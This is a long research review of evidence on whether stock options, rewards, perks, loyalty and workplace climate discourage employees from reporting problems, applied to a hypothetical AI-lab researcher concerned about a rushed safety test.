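Companies might make large option grants when they expect staff to stay anyway, so Aldatmaz and colleagues checked what happened when the stock market fell, since options are then worth little and employees lose little by forfeiting them. The researchers found fewer departures only when the market had done well since the grant, as one would expect if people were staying for the money.

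Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, used individual employees' records that showed when each person's options vested. Shortly after a vesting date, option holders quit at 1.9 to 3.4 times the usual rate. Gong and colleagues estimated that the options had delayed these departures by three to five months. Only voluntary departures rose, and they rose more when the options were worth more.

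A 2004 change in American accounting rules meant that companies would have to take a charge against profits for unvested options they had already granted. To avoid the charge, 723 companies let the options vest early. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) calculates that this shortened chief executives' wait by 19 months on average and let them leave with an extra $0.8 million in options.

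The deadline for early vesting depended on when a company's financial year ended, which companies had fixed long before anyone knew about the rule. Some had to act in 2005, while others could wait until 2006. Departures rose first at the companies with the earlier deadline and a year later at the rest, so an economic boom or another event that affected all of them at once is unlikely to explain the increase. Where a company sped up vesting by one standard deviation more than average, the estimated share of chief executives who left voluntarily rose from 5% to 21.2% a year. Among top executives more widely, departures rose from 8.8% to 21.3%. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2015) reported in an earlier version of the paper that outside directors, who had little unvested equity, did not leave in greater numbers.

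These studies count departures but don't record what people said before they left. An employee who stays for her shares may keep quiet to protect them, or she may spend the extra months pressing her manager to fix the problem. The departure figures would be the same in both cases. In Hirschman's theory, people who can't easily leave have more reason to complain.

Delay could still matter for safety. Suppose Ines has decided to resign and then talk to a journalist. If she stays another four months to collect a payment, the company may have released the model by the time she gives her warning. Her shares vest every month, so after the first year no single vesting date is worth waiting for. For staff on such schedules, the end of the cliff, a tender offer or a lock-up release would probably delay a resignation in the same way.

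### When dismissal costs less

If fear of losing a job keeps people quiet, they should report more when losing it costs them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested this with unemployment benefits in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*. American states set their own benefits and sometimes raise them sharply. People who resign normally don't qualify, so an increase makes dismissal less costly without making it much easier to quit.

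After large increases in unemployment benefits, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, which also recorded more violations and imposed more penalties. If the higher benefits had merely encouraged trivial complaints, recorded violations should not have risen too. At least some of the new complaints seem to have concerned real dangers that workers had not reported before.

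Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that higher benefits led to more complaints mainly at companies with poor employee relations, weak internal controls and little monitoring, where retaliation was more likely. States that raise benefits may also be more pro-worker in general, with stronger unions or a more active safety regulator, but that would probably have led to more complaints at well-run companies too.

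This record-based study comes closest to the situation at an AI developer, because the employees were warning a regulator about physical danger. It supports the cost formula's assumption that people weigh what they would lose if dismissed. But these employees had plenty to fear from losing a few months' wages, whereas dismissal would cost Ines $2.9 million. An extra $500 a week for 26 weeks comes to $13,000, less than half of one per cent of her loss, so higher unemployment benefits would do almost nothing for her.

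The dangers in the study also threatened the workers themselves or colleagues they saw every day. Ines is worried about strangers who might be harmed months later, so she has less personal reason to complain, even apart from the money.

Legal protection is another way to reduce what employees risk by reporting. Employers in most of the United States can dismiss staff for almost any reason, but states gradually made it illegal to fire people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, found that injuries fell substantially in states that adopted this exception. They credit its spread with 14% of the decline in the rate of fatal injuries between 1979 and 1994. Some of that improvement may have come from compensation claims, which make accidents expensive for employers,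 rather than from employees reporting hazards.

Dyck and colleagues found no such benefit from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which strengthened protection for employees who report fraud at listed companies. After it passed, the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13%. That share could have fallen even if employees reported as much as before, because the Act and the scandals before it also put pressure on auditors, whose share rose from 6% to 24%. Dyck and colleagues also point out that keeping their jobs does little for whistleblowers if colleagues shun them, promotions stop or the company goes bankrupt.

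Fear of dismissal is only one reason employees stay silent. Heese and Leonelli (2025) note in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that many employees don't know that a regulator accepts tips, or doubt that it would investigate one.

### Paying people to report

Unlike unvested shares, which people can lose by reporting, a reward gives them money for it. The main American example is the False Claims Act, which allows a private person to sue a company for defrauding the government and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. Many of these cases involve health care because the government pays for so much of it.

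Dyck and colleagues examined 216 alleged frauds at American companies with at least $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each to find out who had first exposed it. Among the 152 frauds exposed by a person or organization outside the company's management and board, employees exposed 41% of those in health care and 14% of those in other industries. The percentages imply only about nine employee cases in health care, so crediting a few cases differently could have changed the result noticeably.

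Dyck and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap between health care and other industries. Rewards might have attracted baseless accusations, but weak lawsuits were less common in health care than elsewhere. Staff in regulated industries might be more alert to wrongdoing, but regulation made no clear difference. Employees did expose fewer frauds in industries with more layers of management, where they see less of what executives do, but the gap remained after they allowed for this.

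Among the employee whistleblowers who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. More than a third of all the employee whistleblowers hid their identity. In three cases that had already settled, the rewards were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, enough to make up for losing almost any career. At the time, employees whose companies had cheated investors rather than the government had almost no prospect of such a payment. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, people who report violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, can now receive 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. The largest award Posner mentions was over $30 million.

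Dyck and colleagues also briefly tested whether employees expose fraud because they own part of the company. They grouped employees of companies with large option holdings (more than $6,699 per employee on average) with shareholders, auditors and financial analysts, all of whom have some reason to protect the value of the shares. This group was no more likely than others to expose fraud. The test is weak because employees were only part of the group, but it does not support the idea that owning shares makes employees more likely to report fraud to outsiders.

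In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied far more cases, with over 5,000 lawsuits under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. Each American appeals court sets the law for its own region, and three of these courts' decisions made it more profitable to sue. Dey and colleagues compared the affected regions with the rest of the country before and after each decision.

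Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits where the rewards had improved. Government lawyers spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, joined more cases and saw more end in a settlement, so the extra cases were not obviously worse. Dey and colleagues also found no fall in the proportion of whistleblowers who had first complained inside the company, although companies often object that rewards tempt employees to go to the authorities before managers have a chance to fix the problem.

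By these people's own account, most of their companies ignored their internal complaints, a tenth tried to cover up the allegation and only 6% opened an investigation. About four in five of these people suffered some form of retaliation, a share similar to that in Dyck and colleagues' small sample, and more than a third lost their jobs. These figures don't describe internal complaints in general, because people whose managers had listened would have had little reason to sue.

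The whistleblowers fared better afterwards than Dyck and colleagues had suggested. Dey and colleagues found online career profiles for 89 of them and judged that 52% had moved to a job at least as good as the old one. They also estimated that whistleblowers' long-term income was about $6,500 a year lower than that of colleagues of the same sex and similar age in similar jobs. They based the estimate on the typical income in each person's neighbourhood, so it would miss someone who earned less but stayed in the same house. A whistleblower could expect an average reward of about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for more than 21 years.

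An external report would be expected to cost Ines $1.83 million, so a reward would have to be about thirteen times as large as $140,000 to make up for her risk. If the reward were a percentage of the money recovered, even a generous one would probably be worth nothing after a badly run safety test, because there would probably be no money to recover.

Studies of rewards and unemployment benefits find that more people report to the authorities when reporting pays better or dismissal costs them less. Employees who respond to these sums would probably also respond to several million dollars in unvested shares, but nobody has shown this with data as good as Heese and Pérez-Cavazos had for unemployment benefits. The most direct attempt, by Call and colleagues, compares companies that differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of shares.

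### Concerns that leave no trace

All of these studies rely on documents that somebody filed. Shareholders sue when they lose money, whistleblowers sue under the False Claims Act when a company has cheated the government, and workers complain to a safety regulator about hazards. Ines's four-day test might break no law, cost shareholders nothing and injure nobody at the company. In that case, none of these datasets would include it, even if the test were dangerously poor and fifty colleagues knew.

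Frauds that nobody exposes are also missing from the records, which could make options look less harmful than they are. Suppose employees expose 20 of every 100 frauds at companies with few options and 10 of every 100 at companies with many, and outsiders expose a tenth of the rest. Researchers would then know of 28 frauds at the first group of companies, 71% of them exposed by employees, and 19 at the second, 53% of them exposed by employees. Options would have halved the number of frauds that employees exposed, but their share of the known frauds would be only a quarter lower. This error runs in the opposite direction from the one that outside attention could cause, and researchers can't tell from the records which is larger.

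Internal reports are the hardest to find. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that their data omit frauds that companies caught early enough to keep from the public. They also credit each case to whoever first exposed it. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they name a regional edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the Enron whistleblower.

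If shares led more people to take problems to their managers, and the managers acted, fewer would reach a court or a newspaper. In the records, the shares would then appear to have silenced people who had in fact spoken up.

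## Experiments on shares, gifts, loyalty and good causes

Company records can't show how many employees saw a problem and said nothing. In an experiment, researchers create the problem, so they know who had something to report. They can also choose at random who gets a gift or a certain kind of share. If the groups are large enough to rule out luck, the gift or share caused any difference in how they behave.

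### Shares people can sell and shares they must keep

Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, compared how willing managers were to report when paid partly in restricted stock, which they couldn't sell for some time, and when paid partly in stock they could sell at will. Restricted stock could make managers more likely to report if they were offered a large reward for doing so, but could discourage them otherwise.

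Their explanation for the first result is that managers who can sell their shares can do so before anybody exposes the fraud, and then they have no financial reason to care what happens to the company.

Suppose a manager who discovers a fraud owns $1 million in shares. If she reports it now, the share price will fall by 10%. If the fraud grows and comes out later, the price will fall by 40%. If she is free to sell, she can take her $1 million today and keep quiet. If she has to hold the shares for two years, reporting costs her $100,000, while silence costs her $400,000 if the fraud comes out in that time. She can then expect to lose less by reporting if she thinks the fraud has more than a 25% chance of coming out.

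But the $100,000 loss is certain, and she can't avoid it by selling first. This may be why restricted stock discouraged reporting when there was no reward to make up for the loss.

The length of the restriction also matters. If the manager can sell in three weeks and thinks there is only a 2% chance that the fraud will come out before then, staying silent costs her $8,000 on average, and she will probably wait. The lock-up on Anthropic's shares in December 2026 had short stages like this, although much of the stock was locked up for longer. Staff at AI developers can rarely expect a reward for reporting a poor safety test, so they are closer to the managers who were not offered a large reward.

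Unlike restricted stock, stock options can be worth nothing. In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson (2020) therefore varied both when an employee could use the options and whether the options had any value. They recruited 211 people who had received options at work, most of them managers or executives. Each read about a department manager who gets about 80% of her yearly pay in options and discovers that a division manager is inflating profits by recording everyday expenses as long-term assets.

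In some versions, a quarter of the options became usable the next day and another quarter each year after that. In the others, the first quarter became usable only after four years. The share price was $30, and the options let the manager buy shares at either $20 or $40. Participants rated how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline website, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

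| First options usable | Options worth $10 a share | Options worth nothing at today's price |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow | 6.04 | 5.45 |
| In four years | 5.49 | 5.80 |

The left-hand column shows the closest any of these experiments comes to testing golden handcuffs. When the options were valuable, people who had to wait four years to use them were less willing to report than people who could use some the next day. The gap was about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers typically vary. When the options were worthless, the people who had to wait were more willing to report.

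Scheetz and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory that people think concretely about close things and abstractly about distant ones. Money available tomorrow should make the danger to the company vivid, while distant and worthless stock options should leave people free to think about right and wrong. Mixed cases should muddle them. The data gave some support to the first prediction but no clear support to the second. Overall, a pattern at least this strong would turn up by chance about 7% of the time, or just under 5% once the researchers adjusted for participants' work experience and self-interest.

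There are other reasons for caution. At least a fifth of participants initially misread whether options were a large part of the manager's pay, though all got it right on a second try. When Scheetz and colleagues asked participants with options usable the next day whether they would sell their stock on discovering the fraud, 65% said yes. They were about as likely to say so when the options were worthless. Using those worthless options would have meant buying shares for $40 and selling them for $30, so many of these participants were probably not working through the numbers in the story.

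The 65% figure nonetheless fits Rose and colleagues' explanation, because it suggests that many people would sell if they could. Most of those asked said they knew this was insider trading, which is illegal. Someone who has sold also has a new reason to stay silent, since a report would reveal what she knew when she sold.

Scheetz and colleagues also questioned 216 employees whose pay did not include options. These employees averaged 5.85, against 5.69 for the option holders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scheetz and colleagues take this as support for Sloan's doubts about the link between options and silence in company records. But they did not assign people to the groups at random, and 57% of the comparison group had previously held options.

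All the averages were high, perhaps because an anonymous report carries little risk of dismissal. The experiment therefore can't show how Ines would behave if she had to sign her report.

### A small gift at somebody else's expense

In *You Owe Me* (2017), Malmendier and Schmidt tested whether a small gift can make people feel indebted, as employees might for their perks, even when a third person bears the cost of repayment. Their subjects were 740 students in Munich, according to the American Economic Association's *You owe me* (2017).

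One student, the buyer, had to buy a product for another, the client, from one of two producers. Each product was a lottery with two equally likely payoffs, and the buyer earned a fixed wage whatever she chose. Before she chose, one of the producers could give her a token, which doubled in value when it was transferred. She couldn't refuse it. The computer matched her with new people after every round, so she had no reason to hope for further gifts in return for choosing a producer's product.

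In an earlier version of the paper, Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) reported that buyers chose what the client would have wanted 92% of the time when gifts were impossible. Fewer than one in ten picked a plainly worse product, but almost half did when its producer had given them a gift. The buyers knew why they had received the gift and estimated quite accurately how often they had let their clients down.

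The gift had a smaller effect when buyers spent their own money and kept the product themselves, and none if the giver's product was much worse. Like a buyer choosing for someone else, an employee who stays silent about a dangerous model returns a favor while the harm falls largely on other people, so this result is a reason to worry that even a few free lunches could matter.

But a company gives free lunches to everyone every day, whereas buyers in the experiment could see that the producer was free to keep the token. When Malmendier and Schmidt tripled the gift, buyers favoured the giver in 50% of cases instead of 68%. They suggest that buyers expected the producer to pass on a gift that benefited them so much, and that people feel less indebted for something they expected. By the same logic, meals and travel that an employer promises in a job advertisement should create little sense of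 debt. An unexpected favour, such as a manager arranging extra leave during a family illness, might create more.

Withholding a gift also had a strong effect. When a producer with the better product kept the token, buyers chose that product less than 60% of the time, compared with over 90% when no gift was possible. A company that cancels its free meals could therefore have less goodwill than one that never offered them.

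Malmendier and Schmidt tested several ways to reduce the gift's influence on the buyer. Telling clients about the gift and the buyer's choice made almost no difference. Letting clients share their profits with the buyer weakened the gift's influence, but clients shared only 30% of the time. When clients could have shared but didn't, buyers became even more likely to favour the giver.

The buyers didn't have to accuse anyone and lost nothing whichever product they chose, whereas Ines could lose her job. No experiment appears to have given perks to randomly chosen employees and counted how many people with and without them reported a problem, so the argument that perks keep employees from reporting problems rests on an analogy with gifts.

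### Loyal to whom?

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) argue in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* that people deciding whether to report someone have to weigh fairness, which requires treating everyone alike, against loyalty, which requires favouring one's own group. They ran their studies on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments.

In one experiment, 142 people wrote briefly about why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse. They then rated how likely they would be to report seven offences, from taking $1 out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, if the offender were a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Those who wrote in favour of justice averaged 4.98 on a seven-point scale and those who wrote in favour of loyalty averaged 4.47, a difference of just under half a standard deviation.

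Participants might have guessed what the researchers wanted, so Waytz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 151 people and presented the essay and the questions as two separate studies. The difference shrank to about a third of a standard deviation.

In both experiments, the essay affected people's willingness to report friends and relatives but made no clear difference to their willingness to report strangers. At an AI developer, loyalty may therefore matter most when a report would hurt someone close to the employee. Ines might find it easier to complain about an executive she has never met than about the team lead who agreed to the four-day test and has lunch with her every day.

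Waytz and colleagues also tested for an effect on behaviour. They asked 157 people to write about fairness or loyalty among Mechanical Turk workers, then showed them a careless piece of work, supposedly by the previous participant. Those who had written about fairness were more inclined to say that this person had broken the rules and to recommend barring them from future studies. The difference was again a little over a third of a standard deviation. Because the score combined both answers, the essay may have changed how bad people thought the work was as well as how willing they were to report it.

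None of these experiments included a control group that wrote about something unrelated, so they can't show whether thinking about loyalty makes people quieter than usual or thinking about fairness makes them more outspoken. Only the first effect would support the idea that an employer's appeals to loyalty suppress reporting.

In another study, 135 people recalled a time when they had or hadn't reported someone they knew. Those who had reported rated fairness as a much stronger motive than loyalty, and those who had kept quiet did the reverse. These accounts may partly be after-the-fact justifications, since loyalty is a more flattering reason for silence than fear.

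Loyalty doesn't have to keep people silent. In a newspaper article about their research, Waytz and colleagues suggested presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to the greater good and putting fairness into mission statements. They cautioned that a five-minute writing task would not make government contractors leak secrets. van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers have to weigh not only loyalty against fairness but also one loyalty against another. They found that the choice depends on how abstractly people think about the situation, and suggest that reminding people of the wider groups they belong to could make reporting easier.

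AI developers may give their employees such reminders without meaning to. If a company tells staff that they work for the benefit of humanity, it gives them a larger group to be loyal to. This could make it easier for them to justify reporting a risk outside the company, unless they come to see the company's success and humanity's interests as the same thing.

### Does a good cause excuse bad behaviour?

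*Moral licensing* is the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad afterwards. An employee who feels virtuous for working at a safety-minded company might be more willing to let a poor test pass than someone at an ordinary software company.

In a related experiment, List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired over 1,500 people who didn't know they were being studied. When the employer gave to charity, 24% more workers cheated the company by neglecting their main task. This increase is relative, so if 20 in every 100 workers had cheated without the donation, about 25 would have with it.

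In an earlier version of the research, described in Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, List and Momeni hired people through Mechanical Turk to copy out text from images and paid part of the wages in advance. Workers could cheat by taking the money and doing nothing, or by falsely claiming that they couldn't read an image. Some learned that the employer would donate to education programmes run by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. The number of cheaters rose most, by 30%, when the message described the donation as made on the workers' behalf. According to List and Momeni's working paper, that version had more than 3,000 workers, and the number of cheaters rose by 20% overall.

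Cheating rose further when the charity money came out of wages. Cheating went up by 25% when the employer moved 5% of the wage to charity, and by 53% when the employer moved 29%. Moral licensing could explain this, but so could annoyance at lower pay.

Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, ran a similar experiment and found the opposite. They hired Mechanical Turk workers to make market-research calls and leave five voicemails. The workers didn't know that the researchers owned the phone numbers and could check which calls they had made. Those who learned of the employer's good works misreported 0.65 fewer calls on average, about the same improvement as from signing an honour code. Learning of the good works didn't stop workers from claiming bonuses they hadn't earned.

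In a separate survey by Burbano and Chiles, full-time employees said they would feel worse about lying to an employer that did good, but only if they believed the good works were real. Burbano and Chiles also point out that the main results in List and Momeni's working paper were statistically significant only when the message said the donation was on behalf of all the workers. Few companies describe their charity that way. Anthropic's donation matching comes closer than most, because its employees choose to give.

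The wider evidence for moral licensing has weakened. In a 2001 study by Monin and Miller, people who were first given a chance to reject sexist statements were later more willing to say that a job suited a man better. According to Donnelly's *Moral Licensing* (2024), a large project called Many Labs 3 repeated the study and found a smaller effect. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao and colleagues, 2024) later found no consistent effect, according to *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*, an entry in FORRT's database of repeated studies. FORRT's *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* records that another founding study also failed to replicate, including in an attempt with 940 people.

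Reviews that pool many experiments show a similar pattern. The first found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which makes pooled averages too high. Xiao and colleagues cite two corrections for this, one of which lowers the estimate to 0.18 and the other to slightly below zero.

*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) offers a reason why the results are mixed. It combines 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correction for missing studies, the effect was about half a standard deviation when people were observed and zero when they weren't. This suggests that a good deed makes a later lapse easier mainly through reputation, because others judge a lapse more kindly when they have seen the person behave well.

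Ferguson (2024), in *Influences of past moral behavior*, pooled 217 results and found that moral licensing was reliable only in studies that gave people a chance to do something bad, not a chance to skip something good. Keeping quiet about a risk could be either, depending on whether the employee signs a misleading test report or just doesn't complain.

List and Momeni's workers were strangers on the internet, so based on the 2025 review, we would expect little moral licensing among them. The experiment's result may have another cause, or it may depend on that one wording. Colleagues at an AI developer see each other's behaviour, so a researcher known for caring about safety could perhaps approve a four-day test without anyone doubting her motives. The same reputation could also protect her if she complained, because her colleagues would be less likely to think she was just being difficult.

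Neither field experiment measured whether workers reported risks. Workers in the experiments had a chance to cheat their employer, whereas an employee who hides a danger may think she is helping the company. If a company's good works make staff feel they owe it honesty, as Burbano and Chiles found, this should encourage them to report risks internally, though not necessarily to outsiders.

### Money and public judgement

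Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, ran an experiment with 471 students in a laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each simulated company had a manager and two employees, and six other students played the public. The members of each company first solved problems together for shared earnings, to build some team spirit.

The manager could then break the law, which doubled the company's fund and cost each member of the public $1. Employees shared in the fund, so the crime could earn each of them up to $3. They had to say in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost an employee $2.50 and the manager $7, but the company kept the proceeds.

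Butler and colleagues varied whether employees would receive $5 for reporting, which would leave them $2.50 better off, and whether employees knew that the public could send them a smiling or frowning face. They also varied, between sessions, whether the public knew that the crime cost them money. The table shows the percentage of employees who were willing to report, with each figure based on 20 to 34 students.

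| What the public knew and could do | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the harm, couldn't respond | 19% | 59% |
| Unaware of the harm, could send faces | 9% | 40% |
| Aware of the harm, couldn't respond | 23% | 21% |
| Aware of the harm, could send faces | 18% | 57% |

The reward made a large difference in three of the four cases. It had no effect in the fourth, where the public knew about the harm but couldn't respond. Butler and colleagues could only guess at the reason, suggesting that payment may have spoiled the satisfaction of doing the right thing. They had also expected the reward to lower the public's opinion of whistleblowers and so weaken the effect of public judgement, but they found no sign of this.

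Public judgement seemed to reduce reporting by roughly 15 percentage points across both columns when the public didn't know it had been harmed. This estimate is shaky because there were so few students. But it is relevant to AI safety, where the public usually can't see that anyone has exposed it to a risk. Ines might expect people to see her as a disgruntled employee rather than someone who protected them.

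Employees who had benefited more from their teammates were also less willing to report. If a student's team had solved twice as many problems as she had, she was about 16 percentage points less likely to be willing to report than a student who had solved as many as her whole team. These students may have felt indebted to the group, which would fit the gift experiments. But students who were bad at arithmetic benefited most from their teammates, and they may have differed in other ways.

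*Reporting Peers’ Wrongdoing* shows that payment can also discourage reporting. This field experiment asked employees of Afghanistan's education ministry to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. Some could earn money by reporting an absence, and some saw examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face. Among those who saw the penalties, 15% reported a colleague when no payment was offered. Offering payment to this group could reduce reporting, because people disliked earning money by harming someone else. Unlike the students in California, these were real colleagues who would go on working together.

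The difference between the two experiments suggests that rewards work better when a report would hurt a distant or powerful wrongdoer than when it would hurt a workmate. An employee at an AI company who reports a rushed test could embarrass both the executives who set the deadline and the friends who ran the test.

### From a few dollars to a few million

Without a reward, between 9% and 23% of the students in Butler and colleagues' study were willing to give up $2.50 to punish a crime. Far fewer would presumably give up the $1.83 million that Ines could expect to lose by reporting externally. But the crime took only $1 from each victim, while the danger that worries Ines could kill people, so her moral reasons to speak are much stronger too. Researchers therefore can't simply multiply the effect of money in the laboratory by the size of an AI researcher's grant.

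The experiments probably understate the effect of loyalty, since writing a short essay or doing a few team tasks in a laboratory creates much weaker ties than three years on the same team. They also leave out most of what a real whistleblower fears, as none of the students in California had to face the manager the next morning or explain the episode to a future employer.

The experiments on shares and most of those on loyalty recorded only what people said they would do, which often differs from what they do. The buyers in Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment and the workers in List and Momeni's made real choices, but not about reporting. Only the Afghan study and the one by Butler and colleagues combined real consequences with a decision to report, and neither varied shares, perks or a sense of mission.

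The participants who had to decide whether to report also knew what had happened, because they had read that a manager had falsified the accounts or learned that a crime would take money from the public. Ines has to decide for herself whether four days of testing was enough, and her shares and her faith in the company may influence that judgement before she thinks about reporting. An experiment could measure this effect only if its participants were unsure whether anything was wrong.

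## Surveys of committed and well-treated employees

Unlike most of the experiments, surveys include people who have worked for the same employer for years. But researchers can't randomly assign them a sense of mission, so surveys are better for identifying which employees speak up than for explaining why.

### Why people say they keep quiet

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses, and only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. Twenty-six of the 34 thought colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it.

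All 40 participants were part-time business students who volunteered for a study they knew was about speaking up, so it may have attracted people who had relevant experiences to describe. The figure of 34 counts everyone who had withheld at least one concern, so it would include someone who had raised nineteen others.

The most common subject that people felt unable to raise was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, mentioned by 15 people, followed by problems with how the organization worked (14) and ethics or fairness (eight). One man at a not-for-profit organization said staff generally kept quiet when they noticed holes in the research process. Their position is close to Ines's with her shortened test. A not-for-profit has no shares to give its staff, so equity can't explain their silence.

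| Reason for silence | Employees who gave it, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Being too junior, new or inexperienced | 13 |
| Being labelled a troublemaker or complainer | 12 |
| A hierarchical or unreceptive organization | 12 |
| Damaging relationships at work | 11 |
| Speaking up would change nothing | 10 |
| Losing the job or a promotion, or other punishment | 9 |
| Upsetting or harming someone else | 8 |
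| An unsupportive boss | 8 |

Fear of punishment, the reason closest to golden handcuffs, ranked well down the list of reasons for staying silent. A woman at a consulting firm said she worried less about promotion than about becoming an outcast "in the family". Staff who joined a company for its cause, and whose friends work there, could easily feel the same.

These reasons overlap, though. Milliken and colleagues argue that employees with a reputation as troublemakers lose their coworkers' cooperation, do their jobs less well as a result, and then miss promotions, so an employee who mentions reputation may also be worried about money. The interviewers didn't ask what employees would lose by leaving, so the study can't show how much that affected them.

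A quarter of the interviewees thought speaking up was pointless. *The Bridge*, published by SIOP, the American society for workplace psychologists, cites some evidence that such apathy is a more common cause of silence than fear. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies, one of them a survey of healthcare workers, in which feeling powerless helped explain why people withheld concerns. A promise not to punish anyone would do little to encourage these employees to speak up.

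Some silence comes from rules that people have never thought to question. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, interviewed employees of a large corporation and found that they hesitated to make even suggestions that would help the company. From this and three further studies they identified five unspoken rules:

- Don't criticise something the boss may have created or feel attached to.
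- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Expect your career to suffer if you speak up.

Belief in these rules helped explain people's silence even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for other known causes. According to a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, people sometimes feel that speaking up would be improper, not sharply afraid of doing so. They may bring such rules from school or earlier jobs and follow them even under a manager who would welcome criticism.

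The rule about solid data is a particular problem for safety testing. Ines thinks four days of testing produced too little evidence to tell whether the model is dangerous. She can't offer solid data that it is, because management cut the part of the test that would have produced that data.

### Suggestions and warnings

In *Employee Voice and Silence*, Morrison (2022) reviewed 158 papers published between 2014 and 2021. She defines voice as informal communication to people higher up that is meant to improve something, so her review leaves out whistleblowing to regulators or the press. She also acknowledges that the standard questionnaires don't cover reports of misconduct, harassment or fraud. Most survey findings on voice therefore concern everyday matters at work.

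Perhaps the most important result in the review is that an employee can show high levels of both voice (speaking up) and silence (holding back). Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) combined earlier studies and followed a group of employees for six months. How much people spoke up depended mostly on whether they thought it would have an impact, while how much they held back depended mostly on *psychological safety*, the belief that one can take risks such as speaking up without suffering for it. Ines might make a dozen suggestions about testing software in a month but withhold her one serious concern about the release date, and she would still score as outspoken on a survey that measured only voice.

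Many researchers now separate suggestions for improvement, which they call *promotive voice*, from warnings about harm, which they call *prohibitive voice*. Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, pooled earlier studies and found that the two were related differently to more than a third of the factors examined, including commitment to the organization, psychological safety and how open leaders were.

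Employees who made more suggestions tended to perform better at their jobs, while those who gave more warnings tended to perform worse. Managers may rate employees lower for bringing bad news, but struggling employees may also complain more, and teams in trouble may have more to warn about.

*Expanding our Understanding of Constructive Voice* (Newton, 2018) surveyed 251 employees at an insurance company and a factory, and looked at whether people repeated themselves. Supervisors were less inclined to listen to or promote employees who kept raising the same problem, but they tended to listen to those who kept raising the same idea. Ines might therefore get further by repeatedly proposing a three-week test than by repeatedly complaining about a four-day one.

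Warnings can still lead to action. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) cites a study by Romney and colleagues of 555 issues that employees raised over four years. Managers treated warnings as more urgent, and the organization acted on 83.1% of urgent issues, compared with 71.1% of all issues. It formally tracked each issue, which may be why it acted on so many. So a warning can benefit an organization even if it does nothing for the career of the person who gave it. Morrison's review adds that people tend to feel anxious when they give warnings and proud when they make suggestions.

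Sources disagree about whether psychological safety matters more for warnings or for suggestions. Newton, who worked on the 2017 meta-analysis, says psychological safety has a significantly weaker link with warnings than with suggestions. An online guide to an earlier review by Morrison, also called *Employee Voice and Silence*, cites Liang and colleagues as finding the reverse. Their study covered far fewer people than the meta-analysis, but the meta-analysis combined studies that measured warnings in different ways. On this evidence, an AI developer can't assume that staff who report feeling safe will warn it about dangers.

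### Attachment to the employer

The 2017 meta-analysis covers affective commitment, or attachment to the employer. According to Newton's summary of the research, committed employees make more suggestions but give fewer warnings. If the same is true at an AI developer, its most committed staff would suggest more improvements to safety tests but would be less likely to say that a model was unsafe.

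If committed employees report fewer risks, it may be because they work at better-run companies and have less to warn about. Few surveys measure how many problems people have noticed, so the results usually don't show whether committed staff withhold more concerns or have fewer.

The mix of studies may also matter. One of the studies Newton cites for the link between commitment and warnings, Sims and Keenan (1998), was about reporting to outsiders. Committed staff might complain less to outsiders and more to their managers, and a total that combined the two would hide this.

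The same pattern could also appear because the survey comes after the warning. If Ines is highly committed when she warns her manager, but gets a brusque reply and loses faith in the company, a survey a month later would record her as an uncommitted employee who gives warnings.

People who identify strongly with their organization seem to speak up more. *Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice* combined 40 studies and found a positive link, whose size depended on participants' education and on which questionnaire researchers used. It also depended on *common-method variance*, the similarity between two answers that arises only because the same person gave both in the same way. If answers about identification and speaking up each correlate at 0.5 with the person's mood that day, and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.5 × 0.5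 = 0.25, which could easily be mistaken for a real effect.

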